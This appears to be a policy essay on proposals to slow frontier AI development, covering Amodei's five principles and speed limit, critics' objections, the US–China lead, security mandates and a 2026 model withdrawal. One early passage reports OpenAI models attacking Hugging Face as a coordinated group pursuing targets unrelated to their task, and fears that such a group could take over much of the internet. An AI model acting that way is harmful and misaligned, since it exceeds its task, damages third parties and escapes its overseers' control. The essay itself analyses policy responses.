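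A 1% monthly risk of something that has never happened would be hard for anyone to measure. METR's outside risk report on AI companies, which the forecasters cite, gives no probabilities. Companies would push assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are cruder than risk estimates, but an auditor can count them and they apply to everyone equally.

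The group's members disagree about when to start slowing down. All of them would slow down sharply once companies would rather fire every human programmer than give up AI, which the members expect to happen between 2027 and 2030. Some would also slow down sharply today, while others think doing so now would make little difference or help only slightly. They all support piloting milder slowdowns now.

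### Amodei's condition

Anthropic's chief executive wants less than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had worked as a fanatical group, going after targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

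Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. The September essay proposes three steps: evaluators permanently embedded in every frontier company, limits agreed between companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

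The essay also makes the claim, which Parrack disputes, that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. Qian quotes a passage in which Amodei says he therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the ways to enlarge it: limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against distillation.

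According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in his second essay that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown limited to that lead can't provide the extra year or two he hopes for in his first essay, unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

However, this ceiling on the length of a slowdown is too low if Chinese laboratories depend on copying. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would need about a year to catch up even if American companies stopped, and a slowdown could last longer than that.

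Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the idea into five principles for a law. Companies would face risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a general duty to let safety keep up with capability. Amodei prefers thresholds to caps on compute for that last duty. A regulator would block a model that passed a set level of ability without matching improvements in safety, but Diario TI notes that the essay doesn't specify those levels. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

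Under the speed limit, the most concrete part of the proposal, a company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

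How much such a wait slows research depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose a laboratory finishes a major model every six months and each time has to keep working with the old one for two and a half months. If the new model speeds up research by 20%, each wait sets the laboratory back about 13 days, or 7% of its progress. If the new model doubles the speed of research, each wait sets it back about five weeks, or a fifth of its progress. The rule therefore slows research only a little while AI is merely a useful assistant but much more during a runaway acceleration, as a speed limit should. It would also slow the laboratory most when falling behind a rival without such a limit was most dangerous.

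### The objections to Amodei's plan

President Trump rejected the September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the same case, and 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so every month counted. Anthropic has delayed its next model by six weeks. If the whole country waited that long and China did not slow down at all, the United States would lose between a sixth and a quarter of that lead. 80,000 Hours answers that China keeps up only with American help. That is an exaggeration, but China does copy American work, so a delay would shrink the lead by less than this.

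Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that there are two ways to win, by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that the plan threatens both. The point about open models is a good one, because a regulator can't order a company to withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But Amodei's law would cover only frontier companies, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier in early December. Whether the law hurt American open models would depend on how Congress defined a frontier company.

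Other critics see a company protecting its position. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, says that rules for laboratories with large legal teams would let those laboratories write them and shut out newcomers. The state-run China Daily took a similar view of the September proposal, which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the newspaper called the proposal a coordinated move to slow China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested. The newspaper compared the arrangement to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

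Anthropic would gain from the parts of the plan that hold back its Chinese competitors, and it has been preparing to go public. But some of the details are hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. A company that wanted to write its own rules would normally ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both, as thezvi notes. Small companies would be exempt until they reached the frontier, and by then the cost of compliance would be tiny compared with the cost of training. Anthropic has also delayed its next model, while Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, by Freedom Bunker's count.

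Le Pogam's other complaint is better. He argues that the November essay discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy, but never how to make the officials who could switch it off trustworthy. This matters because any agency that can block a company's training run can also use that power to favour the company's competitors. Amodei's June essay did ask for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but did not explain how they would work.

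Some people object that the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. thezvi supports the five principles but doubts that they will constrain companies much, because a company can write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which volunteered to admit evaluators, have not given them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. This limited disclosure also affects competition, because companies will wait for one another only if they can tell that the others are waiting.

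### How Chinese laboratories would respond

In December ChinaTalk combined the estimates of copying with the proposals for slowing down and concluded that the United States could slow down alone more safely than most people think. It compared Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader, sheltered from the wind. If the leader slows down, the follower loses some of that shelter.

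ChinaTalk expects limits on compute to reduce the United States' lead substantially but not eliminate it. A laboratory that gives up half its research compute loses much less than half its ability. The Institute for Progress's figures, a 16-fold advantage worth 13 months, allow a rough estimate of how much of the lead would be lost. The estimate depends on whether, as the gap narrows, copying still recovers about half of it or is still worth 6.5 months.

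| Research compute American laboratories keep | Advantage over Chinese laboratories | Lead with no copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |
| A fifth | 3.2 to 1 | 5.5 months | 2.7 months | None |

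The bottom row matches the compute shares that the AI Futures Project proposes, assuming a laboratory had been using half its compute for research. Copying probably loses value as the gap narrows, so the column in which copying recovers half is more believable. In that column, the United States would keep a small lead even under a very strict limit. But the table's estimates rest partly on a few experiments with DeepSeek's R1, and a lead of 2.7 months is within the margin of error of most measurements of the gap.

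Release delays deprive Chinese laboratories of new models to learn from, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap between American and Chinese AI to stay about the same or grow. American companies would lose income, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

This argument is convincing for distillation, which needs a model that people can use. It is weaker for other things Chinese laboratories pick up, such as research ideas that travel with people or discounted training environments, because a release delay slows neither. A delay also doesn't slow the leader's research, so it can't give more time for safety in the way Amodei wants, though it would give testers and software makers longer to prepare.

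Delaying releases would also make the American lead look smaller than it is. Most published estimates compare released models, so holding back the best American models for another six months would make a seven-month lead seem to shrink to almost nothing, and politicians would hear that China had caught up even if the true lead had grown.

### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Qian expects that kind of fear to prevent any slowdown, whatever the true gap is. The people Qian met in Washington couldn't say how large a lead would be enough. The list of supposed Chinese advantages keeps growing, and Qian argues that most items on it are wrong or irrelevant to frontier AI.

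A few famous researchers have gone back to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's surveillance system collects a huge amount of data, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and companies such as the owner of WeChat don't share their data with one another. Laboratories in both countries therefore start training on much the same internet text, most of it Western. They need specialised data for the later stages of training, and Qian considers the American industry well ahead in this.

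Qian also points out that some ways to get further ahead involve advancing American AI, including through recursive self-improvement. A country that did this to make a slowdown possible would be speeding up the development it wanted to slow.

Washington's record on chips supports Qian. Officials who cared about every month of the lead would resist chip sales to China harder than they resist safety rules. Alexander observes that Sacks opposed safety regulation because of China while working to loosen the controls on chips. At least some people seem to invoke the lead when it suits them.

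Still, Qian's political prediction may be too gloomy. Anthropic has postponed a training run without waiting for a larger lead. It is also rational to want a margin when estimates of how far a single Chinese model lags range from two months to eight. One remedy would be for Congress to set the minimum lead in advance, for example by letting a slowdown continue until independent tests put the gap below three months. Advocates could then debate whether the minimum should be three months or five, instead of whether China might have a secret advantage. The tests would have to include unreleased models, because release delays would otherwise distort the results.

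### Rules that could protect the lead

Security mandates are the rules most likely to serve both safety and competition. Securing a data centre against spies also makes it better at containing a misbehaving model. Astral Codex Ten describes SB 53 as the strictest existing AI cybersecurity law, because it makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights. Lohn, however, calls the security demands in SB 53 and the RAISE Act generic and abstract. Both assessments can be right, since there are so few other laws to compare these with.

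Lohn wants specific federal standards, limited to companies that can afford them. SB 53 already has suitable size thresholds, based on a developer's spending on compute and on revenue of at least $500 million. If Congress won't act, Lohn suggests that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might be able to issue directives, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways under both Biden and Trump. But somebody would have to check that companies complied, and the cybersecurity agency is short of staff after layoffs.

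Lohn's broader proposal is for Congress to demand assurances that AI companies can protect the technology before it gives them any public support. The support they want includes energy and water for their data centres, financial guarantees, and relief from rules on construction, privacy and copyright. These companies also complain that China is benefiting from American investment.

The idea deals well with the fact that a laboratory pays for security while the whole country benefits, but the condition is hard to choose. No company can meet SL5 today, so demanding it would amount to refusing support, and a government that badly wants the data centres would soon drop the demand. SL3 is a more credible demand because RAND thinks a company can put the SL3 controls in place within a year. Congress could then raise the standard for each new round of support.

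Better security can also change how a slowdown affects the United States' lead. The AI Futures Project warns that if companies race to superhuman AI with their present defences, China could have the same models shortly afterwards. Slowing research while speeding up security work could therefore leave the United States further ahead at the stage that matters most than racing would. The simple leakage equation gives the same result, provided the security reduces copying and the slowdown is modest.

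A bolder claim is that caution saves at least as much time as it takes. Parrack cites delays at OpenAI from failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. These delays are comparable to the six weeks Anthropic chose to spend on precautions.

The comparison shows that accidents can delay a laboratory as much as planning for them, but not that OpenAI would have gone faster with more care. Training runs also fail for ordinary engineering reasons, and a laboratory may cancel a release out of caution. Amodei concedes that Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, has had similar though less severe incidents. OpenAI remained one of the leading laboratories throughout.

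Suppose an accident would set a laboratory back three months. A six-week precaution then saves time on average only if it cuts the chance of that accident by nearly 50 percentage points, which would be hard to achieve. A testing rule that takes three days needs to cut it by only about three points. The setbacks argument is therefore fairly strong for light rules but weak for long delays, which have to be justified by the harm an accident could do to everyone else.

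Alexander also argues that governments tend to overreact after a disaster. Even a small one, such as a faulty AI bringing down a few websites, might lead to rules as sweeping as those imposed on aviation after 11 September 2001. If light rules now halve the chance of that, they are worth an extra 1% on the cost of training.

### The June withdrawal

The US government can act abruptly even without a disaster. In June 2026, within three weeks of Fable 5's public launch, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos. Anthropic lost sales, and customers who had just started to build on Fable had to switch to something else.

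The withdrawal gave the lead little lasting protection. It probably stopped distillation of Fable only while it was in force, and by November Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. A ban on sales also does not hinder research unless it covers a company's own staff.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* calls the system that grew out of the government's alarm over Mythos a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Companies that resist a licensing law may therefore be comparing it with a freedom they no longer have. Under the law Amodei proposed that same June, a company would know which four dangers the testers were looking for and could prepare. Companies have a much harder time planning for an order that can arrive three weeks after a launch, and investors and customers have to allow for that uncertainty with every new model.

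Beijing will soon face the same choice. In June Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. A model that can break into foreign computers can also break into Chinese ones, and Chinese laboratories usually let anyone download their best models. If the government made them withhold such models, American companies would find it harder to argue that restrictions were slowing only them.
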